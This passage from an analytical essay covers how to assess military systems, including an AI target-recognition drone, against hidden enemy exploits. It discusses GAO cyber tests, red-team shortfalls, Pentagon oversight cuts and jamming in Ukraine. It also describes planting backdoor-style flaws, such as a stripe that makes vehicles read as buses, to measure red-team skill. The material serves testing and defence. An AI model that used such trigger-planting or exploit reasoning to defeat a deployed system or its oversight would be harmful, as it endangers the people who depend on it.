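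The systems were still in development, so engineers may have fixed some of the flaws before troops received the weapons. GAO also picked the nine programmes by judgement, so they aren't a representative sample. But the test reports are some of the best public evidence of how well American weapons withstand a deliberate attack.

### An hour to get in

In one test, two people took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several systems used commercial or open-source software with its default password, so the testers looked it up on the internet.

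A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time testers take to break into a system is a poor measure of its security, because an adversary who can spend months on it doesn't care whether a password takes hours or days to break. By the same reasoning, if a system resists a test team for a week, the army has learned little about how it would resist a year of effort.

Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. When a third team rebooted a system to disable it, the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed for no clear reason. In another test, the alarm detected the intruders, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. A drone's crew might likewise mistake an attack for ordinary labelling errors, so the earlier figure of three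 days to notice a problem looks optimistic.

Programmes also left known vulnerabilities unfixed. One test team found that engineers had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment of a system, and the team used the others to take control. Programme officials said that they had identified a solution but that, for some reason, nobody had put it in place, and they blamed the contractor. In another test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

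In the earlier search example, the enemy had an average of 3.7 working flaws because engineers fixed all 632 that the testers found. If they fix only one in 20, the enemy has 9.6, almost as many as if the army had never tested the drone. One bad programme doesn't show how common such a low repair rate is, but an army should count the flaws it fixes as well as those it finds.

### Why officials doubted the results

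Many of the officials believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They pointed to the security controls they had installed, but testers routinely defeated badly set up controls. Officials whose systems had been tested sometimes questioned whether the tests were realistic, because the testers, they said, had more information and access than an adversary would have.

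Test organisations and officials from the National Security Agency rejected this complaint. Adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and extra access partly makes up for those limits. A state that has stolen the design may also have much of the same information. But the complaint is valid as a caution about how to read the results. If a team starts with a description of the network, the hour it takes to get in is not the time an outsider would need.

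GAO inferred from the limits of the tests that the known flaws were probably a small fraction of the total, but it didn't estimate that total. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team got only 41 hours with the system. Testers looked for the easiest way in and didn't try to list the others. They generally left out industrial control systems and devices that don't use the internet, and they didn't look for counterfeit parts. In one case they couldn't attack the contractor's network, which the weapon relied on.

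Search time alone makes a large difference to the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose a flaw takes 1,000 hours of searching to find on average. A tester with 41 hours has a 4% chance of finding it. Someone who works on the system full time for a year, about 2,000 hours, has an 86% chance.

The testers mostly used simple tools, and a team that gets in with a default password has little reason to try anything harder. Its report shows that the weapon has at least one serious flaw, but it contains almost no evidence about how the weapon would resist a state's best methods, because nobody used them. A default password is easy to change, but testing starts to measure the harder flaws only after engineers change it and the next team has to try a better method.

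These tests covered passwords, networks and ordinary software. They are good evidence about parts like the drone's radio and ground station, but not about its recogniser.

### Red teams and capable states

The review is eight years old, and network defences have improved since then, but the gap between testers and the most capable attackers has persisted. ExecutiveGov reported that DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, ran more than 50 cyber assessments in fiscal 2018 and found that its red teams still fell short of well-resourced attackers who can stay hidden in a network. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reported that in fiscal 2021 the teams lacked the people and resources to routinely imitate sophisticated attacks by a rival state.

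A year later, in its fiscal 2022 *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, DOT&E called the gap large and gave reasons for it. Red teams had too little time on the networks they attacked, limited tools and weak techniques. They worked under unrealistic exercise rules, and nobody planned a campaign from start to finish. Commanders put training objectives first, so they seldom allowed damage that would put real stress on their staff. Intelligence about the most advanced adversaries is also so highly classified that the teams imitating them often can't make full use of it.

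In the same assessments, red teams at two or more major commands couldn't break in or move around even after the testers had given them access to the network. By fiscal 2023, most of the commands and services that DOT&E assessed had effective outer defences, according to that year's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. Commands almost always did better when the testers came back, which is the best evidence in these records that repeated testing works. However, red teams that got past the outer defences generally succeeded, and DOT&E expected a persistent adversary to get past those defences eventually.

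DOT&E also reported that fairly simple radio attacks caused critical disruptions in fiscal 2023. These attacks send harmful data into a system through its antenna, so a defence that monitors only the computer network may miss them. The army's drone depends on a radio and will spend much of its working life within range of enemy transmitters.

By then the red teams had also lost many of their most experienced members over several years, often to better-paid jobs in private companies, and DOT&E expected the losses to take many years to repair. An office that wants more money for red teams has a reason to stress their weakness, but DOT&E was also admitting that its own assessments were less demanding than they should have been. It could compare its teams only with what American intelligence knew about foreign ones, so the true gap could be wider.

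AI testing was at an earlier stage. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E was developing attacks on AI models, working out which tools its red teams would need, and arranging for them to practise on models still in development. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still lists AI among the areas where test ranges need significant and sustained investment before they can imitate an enemy's systems. DOT&E adds that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", and it wants to fill the gaps with simulations that testers keep checking against physical trials.

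### The cuts of 2025 and after

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered a reorganisation that cut DOT&E from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the total had risen to 45 by January 2026. The cyber assessment programme fell from 10 posts to 5, then recovered to 9. The group for land warfare, which would probably oversee a drone like the army's, fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5.

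The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff cuts were one reason, but some programmes had also finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that, as of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes in a faster acquisition track.

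DOT&E's remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped work on an outside institute's contract to manage the data. Electronic warfare has done much of the damage in Ukraine, and Breaking Defense reported that it was one of the gaps in the staff's expertise.

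Hegseth's memo described the lost functions as redundant, non-essential or not required by law, and projected savings of $300 million a year. In a speech that November he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This argument is worth considering, because soldiers go without new drones while the drones are being tested. But Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Congress had also asked for a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, and DOT&E missed the deadline.

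The cuts at DOT&E leave fewer people outside the armed services who can ask what a trial left out, though they won't necessarily reduce the number of trials, because the services run most tests themselves. DOT&E also pays for red teams in major exercises, and these could lose funding too, since the lawmakers put the cut in its budget at almost 80%. Much of GAO's evidence comes from DOT&E staff who had just lost most of their colleagues. The audit identified a risk but didn't confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops.

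### An end to public test reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Readers now officially need a military identity card to see them. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon explained the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities.

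This argument has some merit. The earlier calculation about a stolen test report showed that an enemy who knows which flaws the testers have fixed can search for others much faster. DOT&E's reports were far less detailed, but they listed threats for which testers had no realistic substitute, and an enemy could use such a list to guess which attacks the testers hadn't tried. AI also makes it much easier to combine details scattered across 25 years of reports.

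The removal came too late to keep the old reports secret. On 17 August, POGO, a government watchdog, found the files still available on the Pentagon's site through direct links, and it published its own copies. A foreign intelligence service would presumably have saved them years ago. Keeping future reports private would protect more, but the official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft didn't say whether the Pentagon planned to do that.

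Critics argue that removing the public reports breaks the law, which requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version, and hides poor results from the taxpayers who fund the weapons. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, who finds it "suspicious" that the cuts to DOT&E came before a proposed huge increase in military spending. Most of the public evidence for the red-team gap comes from DOT&E's annual reports, so outsiders will find it harder to tell how far a clean test result holds beyond the test.

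### Who checks the AI

The Pentagon's separate office for the responsible use of AI is also short of staff. As of February 2026, it had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI at that time. GAO's auditors examined uses that included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

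The three people in the central office write guidance that each service is supposed to apply. They couldn't examine all 378 systems themselves, and that isn't their job. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, identifies problems with this arrangement. Its recommendations include defining roles in the forum where officials resolve such issues and setting how often it meets. GAO also wants the Pentagon to address the staff shortage, and suggests that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

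The Pentagon holds that responsible AI should speed up adoption, because troops will use a system sooner if they trust it. Its January 2026 strategy put speed first. GAO accepts the aim of adopting AI quickly but argues that troops will trust it only if the department adopts it responsibly. GAO's audit gives a reason to doubt that anyone in the department is tracking which models have faced an attack. It can't show whether any particular model would resist one, because it examined staffing and management.

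### Weapons after the enemy adapted

The war in Ukraine has produced a few figures for how well a weapon worked before and after a capable enemy adapted to it. The clearest figures are for Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell. When US forces first fired it in Iraq in 2007, 92% of the shells reportedly landed within four metres of the target. The enemy there had no serious means of jamming the shells, and they performed about as well as their makers had promised.

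Russia did have jammers. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that Excalibur hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and only 6% of the time six weeks later. At those rates, a gun crew would need about 1.4 shells per hit at first and nearly 17 six weeks later. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that confidential Ukrainian assessments also put the later rate below 10%, but described the fall as taking months. There is no public count of the shells fired, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error for either source's figures.

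The earlier formula for the drone's overall failure rate also applies here. If a shell hits 70% of the time without jamming and never hits with it, an overall hit rate of 6% means that Russia was jamming about 91% of the shots. The shell may have worked as well as before when it wasn't jammed.

The evidence from missile defence is less clear. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August to 6% in September. The Centre for Information Resilience, a London research group, compiled the figures from Ukrainian air force reports. Officials blamed the drop on changes to the missiles, which now followed a normal path before diving steeply or manoeuvring in ways that threw off Ukraine's American-made Patriot interceptors.

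The change in how the missiles fly probably explains only part of the fall in interception rates. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already described manoeuvring missiles in an August report by the Pentagon's inspector general, so Ukraine was facing at least some of them before the September collapse. Interception rates also depend on how many interceptors are left and whether the targeted city has any. An air force at war also has reasons to distort its numbers, though it would be odd for it to exaggerate its failures.

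Users have complained about small American drones, but there are no good figures on how often they fail. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that many had performed badly in Ukraine, and that drones made by Skydio had flown off course under Russian electronic attack. Skydio's chief executive acknowledged that American drones had a poor reputation there. Skydio's drones use AI to avoid obstacles, so they are more like the army's drone than a shell or an interceptor is. But the attacks were on radio links and satellite navigation, and the reporting doesn't suggest that Russia had found a way to fool the AI.

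### Results that held

Failures get more attention than weapons that keep working, so these three cases can't show how often adaptation succeeds. Excalibur kept working in Iraq, and Patriot kept working in Ukraine, at least for a while. In May 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that Ukraine had used Patriot to shoot down a Kinzhal, a missile that Russia had promoted as impossible to intercept. DOT&E reported that the American missile defence system kept operating in the region throughout the 12-day war between Iran and Israel in 2025. That result is useful because testers can only partly try out the system in peacetime, but it doesn't show that the system intercepted most of the missiles, and the fuller assessment is classified.

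In two of these cases the enemy had little chance to adapt, either because it lacked the equipment or because the war was short. Patriot's early success in Ukraine came before Russia changed its missiles. We would expect this pattern if the original tests had correctly measured performance under the conditions they covered, so the experience in Ukraine does not show that the tests were done carelessly.

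Most of the countermeasures were also of known types. Engineers had understood satellite jamming for decades, and the idea of a manoeuvring missile wasn't new. Better testing against known threats could have given warning of both. The figures therefore show how far performance can fall once an enemy applies a countermeasure widely. It fell by a factor of about 12 for Excalibur and 6 for missile interception. The figures can't be used to estimate how many exploits an enemy is holding in reserve, because an exploit doesn't affect hit rates until it is used.

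An exploit that an enemy had saved for the war would probably be worse in one respect, because it could take full effect on the first day. According to Patt, Ukraine had about six weeks before Russia's jamming had its full effect. If the shells hit 70% of the time for six weeks and 6% for the next six, they averaged 38% over the twelve. If Russia had secretly prepared the same countermeasure and used it everywhere from the first day, the average would have been 6%, and Ukraine would have had no time to fire the shells while they were still accurate or to look for a replacement before they failed.

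## How much confidence a test result should carry

Excalibur's early hit rate of 70% in Ukraine may well have been accurate for the period it covered, but it needed a warning that it depended on there being little jamming. A test report can include such warnings if it makes separate statements about average performance, known threats and undisclosed exploits. For the army's drone, those statements might read:

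| | Average performance | Known threats | Undisclosed exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 300 vehicles in a row labelled correctly | No wrong labels in 40 passes with copies of the enemy's painted panels | One campaign that found nothing, by a red team with a known success rate on planted flaws |
| Conclusion | 95% confidence that the drone mislabels fewer than 1% of vehicles | 95% confidence that the panels fool it on fewer than 7.2% of passes | A 10% probability that the enemy holds a working exploit, if the army started at even odds |
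| Main assumptions | Independent trials, and the same mix of vehicles and weather in use | Independent passes, and copies that match the real panels | Enemy exploits are about as easy to find as the planted flaws |
| What cancels it | A model update, a new camera or a move to another region | A model update or a new panel design | A model update, a theft of design data or a new attack method |

The conclusions about average performance and known threats are bounds, but the 10% figure is a judgement that depends on the army's starting odds and on an assumption about the enemy that no test can check.

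Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, define it in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The main claim in their framework is that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". For the drone, that condition could hide a weakness. If the scope covers only vehicles in ordinary paint, an enemy can put a vehicle outside it by repainting, so the assurance case has to state whether the scope includes paint meant to deceive the drone.

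An assurance case can also expose gaps between specialists' reviews. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, one team looks for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both are satisfied, but neither asks whether a printed patch could make the robot move dangerously.

Their framework calls for a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. The regular intervals matter most for undisclosed exploits, because the army may not hear about a theft or a new attack method. A statement about undisclosed exploits should therefore have an expiry date, after which the army repeats the red-team campaign or stops relying on the old results.

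### Working out the 10%

Suppose the army starts at even odds that the enemy holds a working exploit. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a red-team campaign finds a serious flaw if the enemy does hold one, and $q_0$ the chance if it doesn't. The second rate is above zero because the team may find a flaw that the enemy missed. After $n$ independent campaigns that find nothing, the probability that the enemy holds an exploit is

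$$\frac{(1-q_1)^n}{(1-q_1)^n+(1-q_0)^n}.$$

With $q_1 = 0.3$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one clean campaign lowers the probability from 50% to 44%, and three lower it to 32%. If $q_1$ is 0.9 instead, a single clean campaign lowers it from 50% to 10%. An army should therefore assess the red team's skill before counting its campaigns.

The formula covers only campaigns that find nothing. If the team finds a flaw and the engineers fix it, the army has a different drone and needs another campaign.

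To measure $q_1$, testers need positive controls. They could train 20 copies of the recogniser with a planted flaw, such as labelling any vehicle with a certain stripe as a bus, and mix them with 20 ordinary copies. Red teams would then attack all 40 without knowing which were which. Suppose they find the flaw in 18 of the 20 altered copies and report a serious flaw in two of the ordinary ones. The estimates are $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, but with only 20 copies of each kind, the lower 95% limit for $q_1$ is 0.72 and the upper 95% limit for $q_0$ is 0.28. If the true rates are at those limits, a clean campaign on the real drone leaves a 28% chance that the enemy holds an exploit.

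Each of the 40 attacks has to be a complete campaign. At a month each, they would take one team more than three years, so a real measurement would probably use fewer copies and be less precise. Another problem is that nobody can be sure the ordinary copies have no serious flaw of their own. Kaur considers $q_0$ harder to estimate than $q_1$ and suggests using an upper limit for it to be cautious.

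More copies would not remove the main difficulty, which is that testers can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know how to make. In the earlier case where every red team misses half of the possible exploits, a clean campaign lowers the probability to 36%, not 10%, and no number of further campaigns can bring it below 33%. If every red team misses only a tenth of the possible exploits, the result is 17%. The control experiment would give the same 18 out of 20 in either case. The 10% figure therefore holds only if the enemy's exploits resemble the planted flaws.

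A new attack method can make a test result worthless as evidence. If the enemy's exploits come from a method the red team didn't have, and the team is no more likely to find a flaw when such an exploit exists than when none does, the probability that one exists returns to 50%. HAWK's reviewers were in much the same position once AI had found a better attack.

The starting odds matter as well. In the earlier model of a small hidden search, the enemy had a 97% chance of holding a flaw that the testers had missed. An army that started with that estimate would still put the chance at 78% after the strong campaign, while one that started at 5% would lower it to 0.6%. Testers should therefore report the likelihood ratio, which is 0.11 for that campaign, so that readers can apply it to their own starting odds. Kaur proposes a reporting template with this ratio, both success rates and the positive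 control used. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

### What the probability does to a plan

Suppose the drone completes its mission 95% of the time in tests, and would complete it only 20% of the time if the enemy used an exploit. If $h$ is the chance that the enemy holds an exploit and uses it, the overall chance of success is

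$$0.95(1-h) + 0.20h = 0.95 - 0.75h.$$

At $h = 30\%$, that is 72.5%. The table shows other values, assuming that an enemy with an exploit will use it in the battle being planned.

| Chance of an exploit | Basis | Chance of mission success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Test results alone | 95% |
| 10% | One clean campaign by the strong team | 87.5% |
| 30% | The planning example | 72.5% |
| 32% | Three clean campaigns by the weaker team | 71% |
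| 44% | One clean campaign by the weaker team | 62% |
| 50% | Even odds, before any campaign | 57.5% |

Whether these differences matter depends on the alternative to the drone. If a crewed patrol would succeed 80% of the time, the drone is the better choice as long as $h$ is below 20%. In that case, the army should use the drone after a clean campaign by the strong team but not after one by the weaker team, so it has good reason to find out which kind it has.

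Other decisions don't depend on $h$. If the only alternative is to leave the road unwatched, with a 10% chance of success, the drone is better even if the enemy is certain to have an exploit. If the plan needs a 96% chance of success, the drone isn't good enough even if the enemy has no exploit. More red-teaming would not change either decision, although it might find flaws worth fixing.

An average success rate of 72.5% can also mislead a commander who has many drones. Suppose ten drones each watch a different road. If each independently had a 72.5% chance of success, the chance that fewer than five succeeded would be only 3%. But the same exploit would probably work on all ten. If there is a 30% chance that the adversary has such an exploit, the chance that fewer than five succeed is 29%, more than nine times as high, even though the expected number of successes is the same.

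The calculation doesn't apply to routine patrols, where an enemy would probably keep the exploit hidden and the drone would succeed about 95% of the time either way.

### Should anyone state such a number?

Risk analysts have had much the same argument about terrorism, because terrorists also conceal their plans and adapt to defences. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) argues that probabilities are useful even when the information is poor, since officials will otherwise rely on vague words. A US intelligence estimate in 1951 described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. The State Department had understood much lower odds, and Kent's own colleagues had meant anything from 20% to 80%. If a test report called an exploit a "serious possibility"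 with the same range of meanings, the drone's chance of success could be anywhere from 35% to 80%.

Ezell and colleagues accept that attackers adapt. They propose estimating attack probabilities under the current defences and reassessing them when the defences change. They note that experts find it easier to judge which of two attacks is more likely than to assign an absolute probability to either.

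Adversarial risk analysis tries to improve these estimates by working through the opponent's decision. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe an analyst who assigns probabilities to what the opponent might want, know and be able to do. The analyst then works out what the opponent would do in each case, which gives a probability for each action. The method separates three kinds of uncertainty. For the drone, these are whether a known pattern would work on a particular day, what the enemy wants and has the resources to do, and how the enemy makes decisions, since it may not calculate at all.

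*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version that suits the drone. Suppose analysts think the enemy would fund a secret search only if it expected at least a 40% chance of success, and they estimate that it expects 60%. They are unsure of both figures, so they treat the gap between them as normally distributed, with a mean of 20 points and a standard deviation of 20 points. There is then an 84% chance that the gap is positive and the enemy searches. If the army also thinks a search would succeed 60% of the time, the chance that the enemy holds an exploit is $0.84 \times 0.6$, or about 50%.

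That matches the even odds in the earlier example only because these inputs were chosen for illustration. The method usefully shows which input to question. Its weakness is that the 84% falls towards 50% as the analysts become less sure of the gap, so a figure near 50% may reflect little more than ignorance.

Breaking a forecast into parts can at least expose inconsistent reasoning. Gomez and colleagues asked 96 people to forecast three decisions, including whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants also estimated the decision-maker's chance of success and the lowest chance the decision-maker would accept. About 30% of the forecasts contradicted the same person's two estimates, and nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once. Most of the contradictions remained when participants could revise their forecasts. These were decisions by public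 figures, and a secret weapons programme would be harder to judge.

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) challenged the standard formula for ranking terrorist threats, which multiplies the chance of an attack by its chance of success and the damage it would do. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that a defender's probabilities can be useless because the attacker acts on different information.

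In one example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, reducing its deaths to 100,000, or partly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. Guarding against B looks best if the attacker can't find out in advance whether B would work. If the attacker can, there is a 40% chance that they learn B would fail and switch to A. Guarding against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while guarding against both saves 576,000. An enemy with a captured drone could likewise test painted panels against it and switch to canvas frames if the panels failed.

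An attacker who knows the defender's estimate can also make it wrong. If an attacker knows how the defender ranks five possible attacks and always picks the middle one, the attacks ranked above it never happen. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that experts' forecasts of political events were often no better than guesses.

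Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means considering a range of plausible probabilities and choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose the army could post soldiers on the road to check the drone's labels. The enemy would see them, which would lower the chance of success from 95% to 85% if there were no exploit. If there were one, the soldiers would raise the chance from 20% to 70%. At $h = 10\%$, the overall chance of success is 87.5% with the drone alone and 83.5% with soldiers. At $h = 50\%$, it is 57.5% with the drone alone and 77.5% with soldiers. An army that can't narrow $h$ further than 10% to 50% should post the soldiers, because it would lose four points at the low end of the range but gain 20 at the high end.

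A planner could go further and assume that the enemy certainly holds an exploit. Banks and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning in game theory because it usually leads to pessimistic, expensive plans, even though many opponents are less ruthless or calculating than it assumes. Assuming an exploit would also make red-teaming irrelevant to the choice between plans, whereas robust optimisation still uses the evidence. If the army had good reason to put $h$ between 10% and 15%, for example, the drone alone would have the better worst case.

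Cox's criticism is strongest against a single number that officials treat as a measurement. It is weaker against an estimate of whether the enemy already has an exploit, because making the estimate doesn't change whether the enemy has one. But if the enemy learns that the army considers the drone safe and plans to rely on it, the enemy has more reason to start searching for exploits. The army should therefore keep the estimate secret, give it as a range, and use it mainly to find out which decisions depend on it.

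### Field now, test longer or depend on it less

How much evidence the army needs also depends on the harm done by waiting. Let $L$ be the harm from fielding a drone that has an exploit against it, divided by the harm from delaying one that doesn't. Kaur shows that fielding is the better choice once the odds that an exploit exists are no more than $1/L$. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, even odds are good enough and the army can field the drone without red-teaming. If $L$ is 9, it needs one clean campaign by the strong team. If $L$ is 100, it needs three clean campaigns by the strong team or 19 by the weaker team, and the campaigns must be independent.

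The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also calls for putting the newest commercial AI models into service within 30 days of their public release.

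A good argument for learning in use is that it can produce more trials than a test range easily could. If 500 drones each label 20 vehicles a day, they produce 10,000 labels. If somebody checked those labels and the trials were independent, one day without a mistake would support an upper limit of about 0.03% on the average error rate. The strategy also aims to release updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which would shorten the time a stolen exploit keeps working, as monthly model changes did in the earlier example.

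Peacetime use won't reveal an exploit that the enemy is saving, and test evidence for one version of a system no longer applies after an update. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon's strategy for measuring success by how fast the military adopts AI, not by how reliable the systems are. That is partly unfair, because the strategy memo also calls for measuring each system's effect on missions. But a drone that the enemy secretly knows how to exploit could do well on those measures until the war began.

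In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended the push for speed to intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to adoption. The memorandum still requires testing and verification, calls for standard test methods within 120 days, and plans an AI test range if Congress funds it. It also defines robustness to include performance outside a system's intended conditions, which is closer to what an enemy will exploit than an average error rate is.

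It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. A contract can bind a supplier but not an adversary. Taken literally, the rule means that no adversary may hold a working exploit. A red team could prove a violation by finding such an exploit, but finding none would not prove compliance.

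The military is also building new organisations around these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

People who want more testing can point out that a good campaign changes the odds considerably, and that few people remain in the Pentagon's testing office after the 2025 cuts. Their case for independent testing is particularly strong, because a manufacturer that chooses the attacks, the pass mark and the results to publish can make almost any drone look safe. Kaur suggests fixing the criteria before testing starts, having outside bodies keep some test material secret, and letting independent evaluators judge whether the test could support its conclusion. For the drone, those evaluators could prepare the planted flaws so that the red team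 didn't know what to look for. But longer testing leaves soldiers waiting for the drone, and it helps less once most of the remaining exploits are of kinds that no team can find.

The army could also accept the uncertainty and depend less on the drone. In 2007 the US government similarly moved the emphasis of its homeland security strategy from managing risk to resilience, which Brown and Cox describe as the ability to keep working or recover quickly after an attack. Verified monitors can limit some of the harm, as the 52-metre boundary rule did. The army could give half of its drones a recogniser that a different company had trained on different photographs. If each recogniser has a 30% chance of an exploit, independently of the other, the chance that the enemy can defeat both is 9%. The chance that it can defeat at least one rises to 51%, so complete failures would be less likely but partial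 failures more likely. The army would also have to test and maintain two models.

Limiting dependence is the only one of these approaches that still helps if the enemy has an exploit that no tester could have found. Its drawback is easy to underestimate. Soldiers who check the drone's labels from the roadside face the danger that the drone was meant to spare them.

### Older weapons have unknown weaknesses too

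Supporters of faster fielding can fairly object that no weapon has a known limit on its undisclosed exploits. Excalibur contains no learned model, and jamming still ruined its accuracy. The Soviet Union's radars had no AI in them when Tolkachev gave away their designs, and many of the weapons in GAO's review had ordinary password problems. Human crews also fall for decoys. If the army rejects the drone because its exploits are unbounded, it may end up relying on an alternative whose exploits are also unbounded and whose average performance is worse.

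A fair test compares the drone with a realistic alternative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy has a secret way to defeat the crewed patrol, which would cut the patrol's success rate from 80% to 50%. The patrol's overall rate is then 77%, and the drone is the better choice if $h$ is below 24%, instead of 20%. With these figures, the objection raises the threshold only slightly. It would matter more if the patrol's hidden weaknesses were as likely and as severe as the drone's.

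The drone may well have more undisclosed exploits than the radar, because its model is opaque and sensitive to small changes in its input. Kapusta and colleagues add that engineers usually have no formal theory to guarantee how such a model will behave, and that its opacity makes failures hard to diagnose. A radar engineer who learns of a new type of jamming can often calculate its effect, while the drone's engineers may have to test a new paint pattern to learn what it does.

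Any mass-produced weapon is at risk because its copies are identical, as Excalibur showed. But crews differ, and some will notice a trick that fools others and take control. An uncrewed drone has no such backup unless engineers build one in.

The drone's software can also be fixed faster than older equipment can be replaced. Replacing compromised radars would have taken the Soviet Union years, whereas the army in the earlier example could retrain its recogniser and update every drone in ten days. That speed helps only after somebody has noticed the exploit, and the retrained model then needs a new test report.
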